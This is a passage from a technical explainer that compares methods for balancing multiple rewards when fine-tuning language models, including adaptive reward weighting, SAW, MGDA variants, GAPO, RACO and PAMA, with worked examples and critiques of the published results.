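Lu and colleagues proposed two methods in September 2025. The simpler one is for developers who already have weights for the objectives in mind. It keeps those weights and multiplies the total reward by a factor that depends on whether training has just found a new trade-off. A new result counts as one if it increases the hypervolume (the volume that the results dominate), which happens whenever no earlier result dominates it.

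1. Score the starting model on validation problems, store the result and set the factor to 1.
2. Sample answers to a batch of prompts, compute each answer's weighted total and multiply it by the factor.
3. Update the policy and score it on the validation problems again.
4. Calculate how much hypervolume the new result adds to the stored ones, and store it if the gain is positive.
5. Compute the factor for the next batch from that gain, and return to step 2.

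The factor is

$$m = 0.5 + 1.5\,\tanh(\Delta \mathrm{HV})$$

where $\Delta\mathrm{HV}$ is the gain in hypervolume and $\tanh$ is a function that rises from 0 towards 1. Suppose the only stored result has accuracy 0.80 and brevity 0.50, so it dominates an area of 0.40 measured from zero. The next checkpoint scores 0.78 and 0.60. Its own area is 0.468, of which 0.39 overlaps with the old one, so the gain is 0.078 and the factor is 0.62. A checkpoint that adds nothing gives a factor of 0.5. Lu and colleagues chose that minimum because rewards of zero had made answers longer and less accurate.

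This factor can't shift effort between objectives because it scales all the weights equally. Multiplying weights of 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25 by 0.62, for example, gives 0.31, 0.155 and 0.155, which are in the same ratio. He and colleagues left the method out of their comparison for this reason. Under standard GRPO, the published algorithm should have no effect, because every answer to a prompt gets the same factor and the normalisation cancels it.

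The cancellation may not be exact. Lu and colleagues mention removing the KL penalty from the rewards in the runs for their second method, which suggests that they kept it there in the runs for this one. The factor would then scale the objectives but presumably not the penalty. With their penalty coefficient of 0.001, a factor of 0.5 would act like a coefficient of 0.002.

They also tested REINFORCE, which weights each answer's update by its reward, and RLOO, which first subtracts the average reward of the other answers to the same prompt. Neither divides by a standard deviation in its usual form, so the factor changes the size of the updates. It then works much like a learning rate that rises after a good validation result. This reading fits their observation that equal weights produced the highest factors under REINFORCE but worse results than the other settings, which they attributed to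 overly aggressive updates.

The experiments used MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems that Lu and colleagues split into training, validation and test sets. The accuracy reward depended on whether the final answer was correct. The conciseness reward was based on an answer's length relative to the average of earlier answers, and the clarity reward on the presence of explicit steps, marked by words such as "first" and "second". Three baselines used fixed weights: accuracy-focused (0.5, 0.25, 0.25), balanced (a third each) and efficiency-focused (0.25, 0.375, 0.375). Each cell below gives accuracy, tokens per answer and clarity, averaged over the checkpoints on a run's Pareto front.

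| Algorithm | Weights | Fixed weights alone | With the hypervolume factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Accuracy-focused | 83.2% / 701 / 96.2% | 85.0% / 619 / 97.0% |
| | Balanced | 83.2% / 687 / 93.5% | 82.5% / 683 / 95.5% |
| | Efficiency-focused | 83.7% / 650 / 97.0% | 84.0% / 731 / 96.7% |
| REINFORCE | Accuracy-focused | 78.9% / 837 / 97.7% | 80.5% / 827 / 98.8% |
| | Balanced | 79.8% / 872 / 99.4% | 78.8% / 837 / 97.8% |
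| | Efficiency-focused | 77.8% / 676 / 98.5% | 79.0% / 618 / 100% |
| RLOO | Accuracy-focused | 82.7% / 677 / 96.5% | 82.9% / 813 / 94.0% |
| | Balanced | 82.0% / 720 / 94.0% | 82.3% / 639 / 95.5% |
| | Efficiency-focused | 83.0% / 565 / 96.7% | 84.3% / 700 / 98.0% |

The factor improved all three averages in four of the nine comparisons and gave mixed results in the other five. The largest gain in accuracy, 1.8 points, came under GRPO, where the factor should do little or nothing, so differences of this size may be chance variation between runs. REINFORCE varied so much between identical runs that Lu and colleagues trained each setting three times and reported the run that converged fastest. The method didn't save much training either. Out of roughly 65 steps, the checkpoints on the front came 2.5 steps earlier under GRPO, 1.7 later under REINFORCE and 1.4 later under RLOO.

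### Raising the weight of objectives that help the others

The second method changes the weights themselves and needs no stated preferences. At each step it computes a separate gradient $g_i$ for every objective, which is the direction in parameter space that raises that objective's average reward fastest. The policy then moves along the weighted sum of these gradients. Lu and colleagues ask which weights would make that move raise the plain sum of all the objectives most. To a first approximation, the sum rises in proportion to $\sum_i w_i I_i$, where

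$$I_i = g_i \cdot \sum_{k=1}^{n} g_k$$

The influence $I_i$ is the squared length of objective $i$'s own gradient plus its dot products with the other gradients. It is large when the objective still has a steep gradient and when improving it also improves the others. Maximising the sum outright would put all the weight on whichever objective had the highest influence, so the derivation adds a penalty for moving far from the previous weights. The result is

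$$w_i^{(t)} = \frac{w_i^{(t-1)}\exp\big(\eta\, I_i/\mu\big)}{\sum_k w_k^{(t-1)}\exp\big(\eta\, I_k/\mu\big)}$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\mu$ is the strength of that penalty.

Here is one step for an imaginary model with only two parameters, with $\eta/\mu = 0.1$. The three gradients add up to (2, 3).

| Objective | Gradient | Influence | Multiplier on weight | Old weight | New weight |
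|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (2, 1) | 7 | 2.01 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| Clarity | (1, 1) | 5 | 1.65 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| Brevity | (−1, 1) | 1 | 1.11 | 0.33 | 0.23 |

Clarity and brevity have gradients of the same length. Clarity gains weight because its gradient points in roughly the same direction as accuracy's, and brevity loses weight because its gradient points partly in the opposite direction.

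These changes compound, so if the gradients stayed the same for ten steps, the weights would be 0.88, 0.12 and 0.002. Lu and colleagues prove that the ratio between any two weights stays bounded if the step sizes shrink fast enough, and they use a decaying learning rate to meet that condition. But the bound is very loose. In this example, it would allow one weight to be about ten trillion times another, so it doesn't prevent training from effectively ignoring an objective.

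In the Qwen3-8B runs, the weights started equal. The weight on conciseness fell quickly to about 0.2, and most of the difference went to accuracy, whose weight kept rising. Lu and colleagues attribute this to difficulty, since a model learns conciseness sooner than accuracy. Conflicting gradients are another likely cause. In their single-objective runs, the models trained only for accuracy and only for clarity stayed close to each other, while the model trained only for conciseness moved steadily away from both.

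The table compares the rule with fixed weights. Each cell again gives accuracy, tokens and clarity.

| Algorithm | Accuracy-focused | Balanced | Efficiency-focused | Gradient-based rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 83.6% / 831 / 94.8% | 83.0% / 861 / 96.0% | 83.5% / 842 / 95.0% | 83.6% / 650 / 98.0% |
| REINFORCE | 76.4% / 1,375 / 83.0% | 76.0% / 1,336 / 85.0% | 75.5% / 1,361 / 82.5% | 80.2% / 1,202 / 86.8% |
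| RLOO | 81.5% / 1,100 / 90.5% | 82.0% / 847 / 93.7% | 83.0% / 824 / 94.0% | 82.0% / 701 / 98.0% |

Under GRPO, the rule matched the accuracy of the best baseline with 22% fewer tokens. Under REINFORCE, it was better on all three objectives. Under RLOO, it gave shorter and clearer answers but was a point less accurate than the efficiency-focused weights. It also reached its Pareto front sooner, by 8.9 steps under GRPO, 1.3 under REINFORCE and 8.2 under RLOO, out of about 70.

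The weights don't explain the shorter answers. The rule cut the weight on conciseness to about 0.2, lower than in any of the baselines, but its answers were the shortest. Among the fixed-weight GRPO runs, raising that weight from 0.25 to 0.375 made almost no difference (831 tokens against 842). Perhaps the order the model learned the objectives in mattered more than their final balance. Or the baselines may have produced longer answers by chance, since fixed efficiency-focused weights reached 83.7% at 650 tokens in the GRPO runs for the hypervolume method, though those runs used different training settings.

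Lu and colleagues repeated the comparison on algebra problems, on three other models and on SafeSQL, where a model has to write database queries that are correct and safe from injection attacks. The gradient-based rule gave the best overall trade-offs. With two further models, Ministral-8B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, shorter answers consistently lowered accuracy and both methods gained little. Lu and colleagues suspect that these models had already learned what they could in pre-training, or lacked the capacity to improve on everything at once. When objectives do conflict, changing the weights can only affect which one is sacrificed.

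### Weighting by relative spread

SAW, the method that He and colleagues propose, needs no extra gradients. It measures how much each reward varies across the current batch, relative to its average, and shares out the weight accordingly:

$$\mathrm{CV}_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\mu_k + \delta}, \qquad \omega_k = \frac{\mathrm{CV}_k}{\sum_{l}\mathrm{CV}_l}$$

$\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ are the mean and standard deviation of reward $k$ over the batch, $\mathrm{CV}_k$ is the coefficient of variation, and $\delta$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. With GRPO, the weights $\omega_k$ multiply the raw rewards before the sum. With GDPO, they multiply the separately normalised advantages, along with a factor equal to the number of objectives, which keeps the total at its usual size. The method calculates the weights from the current batch alone.

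For example, the batch might consist of only the four answers for which GDPO gave the wrong result in the earlier example. The nearly solved reward (0.90, 1.00, 0.95, 0.95) has a mean of 0.95 and a standard deviation of 0.041, so its coefficient of variation is 0.043. The reward still being learned (0.40, 0, 0, 0) has a mean of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.20, so its coefficient of variation is 2.0. The weights are therefore 0.02 and 0.98.

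| Answer | Nearly solved reward | Reward still being learned | GDPO advantage | GDPO advantage with SAW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.40 | +0.28 | +2.89 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0 | +0.72 | −0.93 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0 | −0.50 | −0.98 |
| 4 | 0.95 | 0 | −0.50 | −0.98 |

Answer 1, the only one that made real progress, now comes first by a wide margin.

He and colleagues tested SAW on tool calling, with rewards for correctness and format, and on summarizing Reddit posts, with another language model scoring quality and conciseness out of 10 each. They also tested Lu and colleagues' gradient-based rule. The table shows accuracy for tool calls and the total score out of 20 for summaries.

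| Test | Algorithm | Equal weights | Gradient-based rule | SAW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls, 1.5 billion parameters | GRPO | 32.55% | 33.41% | 33.53% |
| | GDPO | 33.82% | 33.93% | 34.02% |
| Tool calls, 3 billion parameters | GRPO | 36.27% | 35.60% | 36.35% |
| | GDPO | 35.58% | 36.43% | 36.62% |
| Summaries, 1.5 billion parameters | GRPO | 18.20 | 18.76 | 18.80 |
| | GDPO | 18.80 | 18.94 | 19.07 |

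SAW came first in every row, although often by very little. On tool calls it beat equal weights by 0.1 to 1.0 points, and it beat the gradient-based rule by 0.2 points or less in three of four comparisons. Each figure is an average of four evaluations, so it doesn't measure how much results would vary between training runs. The training curves are better evidence that the method works as intended. Once correctness levelled off in the smaller model's GRPO run, the format reward rose sooner with SAW than with either alternative.

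SAW also adds little training time. A GRPO step on the 3-billion-parameter model took 119 seconds with equal weights, 122 with SAW and 344 with the gradient-based rule, which needs extra passes through the model for each objective.

The method can fail when relative spread is a poor sign of how much remains to be learned. For a yes/no reward that the model earns with probability $p$, the coefficient of variation is $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$, which is 0.23 at 95%, 1 at 50% and almost 10 at 1%. An objective that the model hardly ever meets therefore gets most of the weight, even if the model cannot learn it.

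Low spread is equally ambiguous, because the answers could all be mediocre or all be excellent. In the tool-calling run, weight moved away from correctness once the correctness reward levelled off, but the finished models still got only about a third of the benchmark right.

Noise can also raise a reward's spread, and GRPO compounds the problem because it already gives more influence to the reward that varies most. If two unrelated rewards have the same mean and standard deviations of 1 and 5, SAW gives the second five times the weight of the first. Their weighted standard deviations are then in the ratio 1 to 25, so the first reward almost disappears from the update. If the second reward varies more only because it is noisier, SAW makes matters worse. This is a good reason to use SAW with GDPO, which normalises each reward separately and so removes the original difference in spread.

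Finally, the formula requires positive rewards, so SAW first subtracts each reward's lowest possible value. He and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of this value matters. For example, a length penalty that averages −1 with a standard deviation of 0.5 has a coefficient of variation of 0.5 if its lowest possible value is −2. If the penalty could in principle reach −100, the coefficient is 0.005 and the penalty gets a hundredth of the influence, although no answer ever comes near that minimum.

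### Who sets the priority

Adjusting a weight automatically can override what the developer wanted. The tenancy service prices a wrong answer at 50 cents and 1,000 tokens at 1 cent. Those prices don't change when the model gets better at writing concisely, so there seems to be no reason to change the weights either.

Under RLOO, the gradient-based rule lost one point of accuracy compared with the efficiency-focused weights and saved 123 tokens per answer. At the tenancy service's prices, the lost accuracy costs 0.5 cents per question and the saved tokens are worth 0.12 cents. The service would be better off with the fixed weights unless it valued the extra clarity at more than 0.38 cents per question. Under GRPO there is no such trade-off, because the rule's model was at least as good as the accuracy-focused one on every measure.

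The gradient-based rule picks the weights that most improve the unweighted sum of the rewards, so a point on one objective counts as much as a point on any other, even if nobody chose to value them equally. It also reduces the influence of objectives whose gradients oppose the rest. If closing the accuracy gap between native and non-native speakers slowed progress on overall accuracy, the rule could therefore reduce the weight on closing it. This is a prediction from the formula, since these experiments didn't include a fairness reward.

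It is easy to correct the first problem. If the developer values the objectives at $p_1, \dots, p_n$, the same derivation applies to the sum $\sum_k p_k V_k$, where $V_k$ is the average reward on objective $k$. The influence becomes

$$I_i = g_i \cdot \sum_{k=1}^{n} p_k\, g_k$$

The training weights still change, but towards a goal that a person has set. An objective with a high $p_k$ can lose training weight if training on other objectives also improves it.

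The best reply to the objection is that the weights used in training are different from the priorities used to judge the result. Fixed training weights don't guarantee the intended balance either, as the GDPO runs with a halved length weight showed. If adjusting the weights during training brings the model closer to the developer's stated priority, doing so is as consistent with that priority as changing the learning rate would be. But this reply works only if someone has written the priority down and uses it to choose the final model.

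Several methods keep the stated weight in the formula and multiply it by a factor determined during training. They differ in how far the resulting weight can drift from the stated one. For SAW, He and colleagues suggest multiplying each reward by a priority weight, which leaves the reward's coefficient of variation unchanged. If accuracy and brevity have equal priority, and the model currently earns their yes/no rewards 60% and 95% of the time, SAW weights accuracy 3.6 times as heavily as brevity, so the developer controls only the starting point of that ratio.

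*Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* uses the average reward instead of its spread. It multiplies the stated weight by $(1-s)^\gamma$, where $s$ is the fraction of the way the average has risen from the lowest possible reward to the highest. With the same two rewards and $\gamma = 1$, the factors are 0.40 and 0.05, so accuracy counts eight times as much. At $\gamma = 0.5$ it counts 2.8 times as much, and at $\gamma = 0$ the stated weights are unchanged. A developer can therefore use the exponent to control how much drift to allow. With one training run per setting, the method beat GDPO on correctness in 12 of 15 benchmark comparisons.

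The paper points out a weakness in its formula, which is that the model may not be able to use all the room left on a scale. If 40% of the problems are beyond the model, accuracy keeps at least 40% of its stated weight for the whole run, while brevity loses almost all of its weight. The formula also does nothing to preserve what the model has already learned, since the weight on brevity recovers only after answers have started to lengthen again.

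*DVAO* looks adaptive but turns out to respect the stated weights. It multiplies each weight by the reward's standard deviation within the group and applies the product to the separately normalised advantage. The normalisation divides by that same standard deviation, so the two cancel:

$$A_i = \frac{\sum_k w_k\,\sigma_k\,A_{k,i}}{\sum_l w_l\,\sigma_l} = \frac{\sum_k w_k\,\big(r_{k,i} - \mathrm{mean}(r_k)\big)}{\sum_l w_l\,\sigma_l}$$

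The numerator is the same as GRPO's, the weighted total minus its average. Only the denominator is new, and it is never smaller than GRPO's, so the updates are never larger. For any one prompt, the developer's chosen trade-off between the objectives stays the same. On five maths benchmarks, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained this way averaged 42.2% accuracy with 99.9% of answers within the length limit, compared with 39.0% and 96.4% for the weighted sum under GRPO. With 8 billion parameters, the gain in accuracy was smaller, 47.5% compared with 46.3%.

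A developer can also decide in advance which weights may change, and by how much. *What to Edit Next* (2026) describes a model, trained with five rewards, that proposes six follow-up edits to a user's image. Only the weights on length and diversity change during training, in response to set targets. The diversity pressure has a cap, because too much can make the model invent unrelated objects just to make its suggestions look different. In constrained training, multipliers also adjust the weights automatically, but towards limits that someone has chosen.

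### When each rule is worth its cost

Developers have little reason to use the hypervolume factor with GRPO, because the factor requires a validation run after every update and GRPO's normalisation removes most or all of its effect. With REINFORCE or RLOO, they should try a few learning rates first, since changing the learning rate is the nearest equivalent to using the factor and requires no extra computation per step.

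The gradient-based rule needs a lot of compute even in the reduced form that Lu and colleagues used, which takes gradients only from the middle layers. Their runs with it took 24 hours on eight GPUs, compared with 14 hours for the hypervolume runs. At that rate, the rule still takes about one and a half times as long to reach the front under GRPO, even though it needs 12% fewer steps. The full version used by He and colleagues multiplied the time per step by 2.6 to 2.9 with two objectives, and a third would add more.

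Even so, one run that adjusts the weights during training uses less compute than a sweep of five fixed-weight runs. It makes sense for a developer who has no firm priorities, has enough compute for only one or two runs and would accept any reasonable compromise. A developer who knows how much of one objective to give up for a gain in another would do better to use the compute for a second fixed-weight run.

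SAW adds less than 3% to the time per step, so its main drawback is the risk of setting a wrong weight. It suits reliable rewards with a natural zero, when the model can make progress on all of them but learns some much faster than others. A developer can easily check for this by logging each reward's mean and spread during an ordinary run. If all the rewards are still improving at the end, SAW has no finished objective whose weight it should reduce. If one levels off early, SAW with GDPO is worth trying, with a minimum weight for any objective that must not get worse. The developer can then use the stated priorities to choose which checkpoint to keep. A fixed weight is safer for noisy rewards, such as a gap estimated from 20 non-native speakers per batch.

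## Combining gradients instead of rewards

Methods that adjust the weights during training still allow updates that make one objective worse. Other methods compute a separate gradient for each objective and use these gradients to look for a step that improves every objective.

### When a step helps one objective and harms another

A small step $d$ in parameter space changes an objective with gradient $g_i$ by about $g_i \cdot d$. The change is positive if the angle between $g_i$ and $d$ is less than 90 degrees and negative if it is more. Two gradients therefore conflict when $g_1 \cdot g_2$ is negative, because a small step along either one harms the other objective.

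Suppose a model has two parameters, and its gradients are (4, 1) for accuracy and (−1, 1) for brevity. Their dot product is −3, so the two objectives conflict. Weighting the gradients equally, at 0.5 each, gives a step along (1.5, 1), which raises accuracy by 7 and lowers brevity by 0.5 per unit of learning rate. A step along (0, 1) would raise both by 1, but equal weights don't produce it because the accuracy gradient is larger and dominates the average. Weights of 0.2 for accuracy and 0.8 for brevity would produce it, but they may stop working as soon as the gradients change.

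### The shortest combination of the gradients

The multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA), which Désidéri published in 2012, recalculates the weights at every step. It looks for the direction in which the objective that gains least still gains as much as possible:

$$\max_{\|d\|\le 1}\;\min_i\; g_i\cdot d$$

The smallest gain is also the lowest possible weighted average of the gains. We can therefore replace the minimum over objectives with a minimum over weights $c_i$ that are at least zero and sum to 1. The order of the maximum and the minimum doesn't matter here, so we can fix the weights first. For fixed weights, the best direction is along $\sum_i c_i g_i$, and the average gain is the length of that arrow. What remains is to find the weights that make the arrow shortest:

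$$\min_{c}\;\Big\|\sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i\, g_i\Big\| \qquad \text{with } c_i \ge 0,\;\; \sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i = 1$$

If $g^*$ is the shortest weighted average of the gradients, a step along it improves every objective at a rate of at least $\|g^*\|^2$. If some objective improved more slowly, moving a little weight to its gradient would make the average shorter. Objectives with a positive weight all improve at exactly $\|g^*\|^2$, and Li and colleagues state as a theorem that MGDA improves them at the same rate.

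With two objectives the weights have a closed form:

$$c_1 = \frac{\|g_2\|^2 - g_1\cdot g_2}{\|g_1-g_2\|^2}, \qquad c_2 = 1-c_1$$

If $c_1$ falls outside the range from 0 to 1, MGDA uses whichever of 0 and 1 is nearer. In the example, $c_1$ is (2 + 3)/25, or 0.2, so MGDA steps along (0, 1).

A developer could also treat accuracy for native speakers and accuracy for non-native speakers as two objectives. The tenancy assistant started at 84% for both, so equal gains would have prevented the gap from opening. They would have left an existing gap unchanged.

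These guarantees hold for very small steps along exact gradients. Language-model training estimates gradients from a batch of answers and usually passes them through Adam, an optimiser that rescales each parameter's update separately, so a training step can still harm an objective.

### Pareto stationarity

When the shortest combination has length zero, no direction improves every objective to a first approximation, and MGDA stops. Such a point is Pareto stationary, which means that some choice of weights gives

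$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i\, g_i = 0$$

Every Pareto-optimal model meets this condition, but so can models that are not Pareto optimal. The condition concerns only very small changes to the parameters, so a model that is better on every objective may exist further away. It also holds whenever any one objective has a zero gradient, even if the others could still improve a lot, because MGDA can put all the weight on that objective.

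*MGDA-Decoupled* illustrates this with two losses that are both minimized at the point (0, 1). One of them is zero everywhere on the circle of radius 1. MGDA moves to the circle and gets stuck because that loss's gradient is zero there. Every point on the circle is Pareto stationary, but only (0, 1) is Pareto optimal. Minimizing the equally weighted sum of the two losses reached (0, 1) in 1,201 steps.

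A GRPO run could stall in a similar way. If every answer in a batch is within the length limit, the length objective has a zero gradient. MGDA then gives the length objective all the weight, so the model learns nothing about accuracy from that batch.

### What a large gradient means

Suppose two gradients are perpendicular, with lengths 1 and 3. MGDA gives the first a weight of 9/(1 + 9), or 0.9, and the second a weight of 0.1. The step is (0.9, 0.3), and both objectives gain 0.9. The gradient-based rule of Lu and colleagues instead gives more weight to the longer gradient. With equal starting weights and the same settings as in the earlier example, one update changes the weights to 0.31 and 0.69, and further updates widen the difference.

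MGDA gives less weight to an objective with a large gradient, because a small share of the step already improves it. Lu and colleagues' rule gives such an objective more weight, because the total reward rises fastest in that direction. Either choice can be wrong, since a gradient can be long simply because of the reward's units. Multiplying a reward by 3 makes its gradient three times as long, which gives the objective more influence in a weighted sum and less under MGDA.

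Noise also lengthens a gradient, so MGDA would tend to give little weight to an objective estimated from few people, such as the accuracy gap in a batch with only 20 non-native speakers.

When an objective is nearly solved, its gradient shrinks, so MGDA gives it more weight and slows progress on the objectives that still need work. Most adaptations of MGDA for language models try to correct this.

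### Correcting for gradient size

GAPO, which Li and colleagues introduced in July 2025, rescales the gradients before looking for the shortest combination:

$$\min_{c}\;\Big\|\sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i\, \frac{g_i}{\|g_i\|^{p}}\Big\|$$

The model then moves along that combination. Li and colleagues tried $p = 1$ and $p = 2$, and proved that each objective with a positive weight improves in proportion to $\|g_i\|^p$. In the example with lengths 1 and 3, the improvements are in the ratio 1 to 3 at $p = 1$ and 1 to 9 at $p = 2$.

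With two objectives and $p = 1$, both rescaled gradients have length 1. The shortest combination of two vectors of equal length always weights them equally, so GAPO averages the two gradients and doesn't need to search for the weights.

Li and colleagues trained Mistral-7B with PPO to be helpful and harmless, two goals that often conflict when a user asks for something dangerous. The table shows scores from the two trained reward models and the share of answers that counted as harmless.

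| Training | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Harmless answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.33 | 1.78 | 69.2% |
| Helpfulness only | 9.52 | −11.77 | 38.9% |
| Harmlessness only | −7.21 | 13.05 | 99.5% |
| Adaptive reward weights | 6.93 | 6.08 | 79.8% |
| MGDA | 7.34 | 5.94 | 79.6% |
| GAPO, $p = 1$ | 7.48 | 7.92 | 83.8% |
| GAPO, $p = 2$ | 7.67 | 6.81 | 82.2% |

Both versions of GAPO beat MGDA and adaptive weights on both objectives. The reward models that scored the answers also provided the training signal, so the scores could partly reflect those models' errors. When GPT-4o judged the answers instead, the GAPO version with $p = 1$ was clearly better than the other.

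This comparison does not include an ordinary weighted sum, and it is not entirely clear which update Li and colleagues used. They apply the weights to the rescaled gradients in the main text but to the ordinary losses in the appendix. With two objectives and $p = 1$, the appendix's version would be an equal-weight sum.

*MGDA-Decoupled*, from April 2026, uses the size of each loss to judge how much remains to be learned. The method is for DPO, with separate preference pairs for each objective. It finds the weights from gradients divided by their losses, then applies those weights to the original gradients:

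$$\min_{c}\;\Big\|\sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i\, \frac{g_i}{\mathcal{L}_i}\Big\|, \qquad d = \sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i\, g_i$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_i$ is the DPO loss for objective $i$. If both losses are equal, the gradients of lengths 1 and 3 get weights of 0.9 and 0.1, as in MGDA. If the first objective is nearly solved, with a loss of 0.1 against 0.9 for the second, the weights become 0.1 and 0.9. This method solved the circle problem in 265 steps, compared with 319 for gradients rescaled to length 1.

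MGDA loses its guarantee if it uses one set of gradients to find the weights and another to take the step. In the conflict example, losses of 0.6 for accuracy and 0.2 for brevity give weights of 0.51 and 0.49. The step is then (1.55, 1), which lowers brevity by 0.55.

The method also assumes that every loss can fall to about zero. The DPO loss starts at 0.69, and if annotators agree on the better answer only 70% of the time, it cannot fall below 0.61. As training approaches that minimum, the gradient shrinks toward zero while the loss stays large. Nearly all the weight then goes to that objective, and training can stall as it does under MGDA.

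The experiments trained Gemma-2-2b-it and Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct for instruction following, honesty, helpfulness and truthfulness. GPT-4o compared their answers with the best-rated answers in the dataset. The decoupled method raised Gemma's overall net win rate (wins minus losses) by 2.3 points over the starting model, and no other method's gain was statistically significant. It raised Qwen's rate by 4.7 points, compared with 4.1 points for rescaling gradients to length 1.

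It also beat equal weights on all four objectives with both models, which *MGDA-Decoupled* interprets as a sign that the method gets closer to the Pareto front. But the differences were only 0.3 to 0.7 points on Gemma and 0.3 to 1.4 on Qwen. The significance tests compared each method with the starting model, so they don't show whether these differences are significant.

### Keeping the developer's priorities

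None of these methods lets a developer say that one objective matters more than another. Li and colleagues therefore added a version called P-GAPO, which rescales each gradient to length 1 and adds them with the developer's weights $w_i$:

$$d = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,\frac{g_i}{\|g_i\|}$$

This is a weighted sum that automatically corrects for scale, much as GDPO normalises each reward before weighting it. It no longer searches for a step that helps every objective, so in the conflict example, weights of 0.8 and 0.2 would lower brevity.

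RACO, which Chen and colleagues presented at ICML 2026, keeps the weighted sum but corrects it where objectives conflict. It works with DPO losses, as follows:

1. Compute the ordinary weighted gradient $g_0 = \sum_i w_i g_i$.
2. Consider every step within a distance of $\rho\|g_0\|$ from it, where $\rho$ is a setting between 0 and 1. Among these, find the step with the largest gain for the objective that gains least. The solution gives each gradient a correction weight $c_i$.
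3. Cut any correction weight that exceeds the developer's weight $w_i$ for that objective.
4. Move along the weighted gradient plus the correction:

$$d = g_0 + \rho\,\|g_0\|\,\frac{G}{\|G\|}, \qquad G = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \min(c_i, w_i)\, g_i$$

Without the third step, this is CAGrad, an older method from multi-task learning. The table compares the main rules on both examples, with every update scaled to length 1. RACO uses equal weights and $\rho = 0.4$.

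| Rule | Gains with gradients of length 1 and 3 | Gains for accuracy and brevity |
|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight sum | 0.32 and 2.85 | 3.88 and −0.28 |
| MGDA | 0.95 and 0.95 | 1.00 and 1.00 |
| GAPO, $p = 1$ | 0.71 and 2.12 | 2.03 and 0.70 |
| RACO | 0.60 and 2.39 | 3.03 and 0.29 |

RACO turns the loss in brevity into a small gain and keeps most of the gain in accuracy.

Cutting the correction weights stops a low-priority objective from taking over the update, but it can also remove the benefit to that objective. Chen and colleagues give a small example with objective weights of 0.05 and 0.95. After one step, CAGrad reduced both losses. RACO, which cuts the correction weights, raised the low-priority loss from 1.41 to 1.51, while the plain weighted sum raised it to 1.47. After 100 steps, the plain sum had the lowest weighted loss at 0.20, compared with 0.22 for RACO and 0.27 for CAGrad.

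Chen and colleagues also prove that any point RACO converges to is a stationary point of the plain weighted loss, where that loss has zero slope. Any advantage over training on the weighted loss directly must therefore come from reaching a better stationary point, or from having a better model before training converges. They acknowledge that the proof assumes exact gradients rather than gradients estimated from batches.

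The experiments covered two tasks. In the first, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B were trained to summarise Reddit posts, with quality and either conciseness or faithfulness as the objectives. In 60% of the 92,858 pairs for quality and conciseness, the higher-quality summary was the longer one. The two objectives rank the summaries in such a pair in opposite orders, so no update can improve both on that pair, and any joint improvement has to come from the other 40%.

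With a weight of 0.8 on quality, all the methods improved Llama's quality score, but only RACO also improved conciseness. Across five weight settings, RACO had the best Pareto front on both models, ahead of the weighted DPO loss and AMoPO, a method with adaptive weights.

The second task was answering potentially harmful questions helpfully and harmlessly, with Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models of 4 billion parameters. GPT-5.1 compared RACO's answers with those from the two baselines, giving priority to harmlessness. With a weight of 0.8 on helpfulness, RACO won between 53.0% and 76.5% of the time in each of the eight comparisons. With equal weights, it won less than half of the time in three of the eight. All these percentages correspond to whole numbers out of 166, which suggests that the test was small and that 53% is close to a tie.

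### Replacing gradients with advantages

*Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models* (He and Maghsudi, 2025) presents PAMA, which avoids computing a separate gradient for each objective. The rewards all score the same answer, so each objective's gradient for that answer is the same vector multiplied by a different advantage. The shortest combination of the advantages gives an upper bound on the length of the shortest combination of the gradients, and it is much easier to find.

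The method also replaces negative advantages with zero, so training never pushes the model away from a bad answer. The shortest combination is then just the smallest advantage:

$$A = \min_i\; \max(A_i,\, 0)$$

PAMA uses the smallest of an answer's advantages, so an answer with advantages of 0.8 for humour and 0.3 for length counts as 0.3. If the length advantage is −0.1, the answer has no effect. PAMA has no weights for the developer's priorities. Multiplying a reward by a larger number reduces that objective's influence, because its advantage is then the smallest less often.

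He and Maghsudi claim to prove that PAMA converges to a Pareto stationary point, but their proof omits the average over answers and treats the policy as a single probability. If the rule applies to each answer separately, as the formula suggests, the omission matters because PAMA can stop before reaching such a point. Suppose a model gives three answers equally often: one correct but long, one short but wrong, and one long and wrong. No answer is above average on both objectives, so PAMA makes no update, even though moving probability from the third answer to the other two would improve both objectives.

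The experiments always rewarded longer answers, though a developer trying to save compute would want shorter ones. They compared PAMA with a fixed weighted sum and a version of MGDA that also works on advantages but keeps the negative ones. The table shows the average rewards on test data.

| Model and objectives | MGDA on advantages | Weighted sum | PAMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (125 million parameters), sentiment and length | 1.47 and 1.19 | 1.62 and 1.23 | 2.32 and 1.42 |
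| Llama 2 (7 billion parameters), harmlessness and length | −0.28 and 9.08 | −0.13 and 5.35 | 0.44 and 3.14 |

In He and Maghsudi's GPT-2 experiment, which used eight random seeds, PAMA was better on both objectives. With Llama 2, it had the highest harmlessness reward but the lowest length reward, so all three results are on the Pareto front. That comparison used one seed, as did a third comparison on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, where PAMA had the highest humour and length rewards. None of the experiments compares PAMA with MGDA on actual gradients, and a later reimplementation of PAMA scored poorly.

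### What PAMA saves

MGDA finds its weights from the dot products between gradients. With $n$ objectives and $d$ parameters, this takes about $n^2 d$ operations, whereas PAMA needs about $n$. In He and Maghsudi's example of 10 objectives and 10 billion parameters, the count falls from a trillion operations to 10. They conclude that methods like MGDA are infeasible for large models.

A trillion operations is a small part of a training step. By the usual estimate, training on one token takes about six operations per parameter, so a batch of 32 answers with 500 tokens each would need about $10^{15}$ operations on that model, not counting those for generating the answers. Finding the weights with fewer operations saves about 0.1% of this, or about 0.004% with only two objectives. Dot products are slow for their operation count because they depend on memory speed, but *MGDA-Decoupled* also describes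 this overhead as negligible with four objectives.

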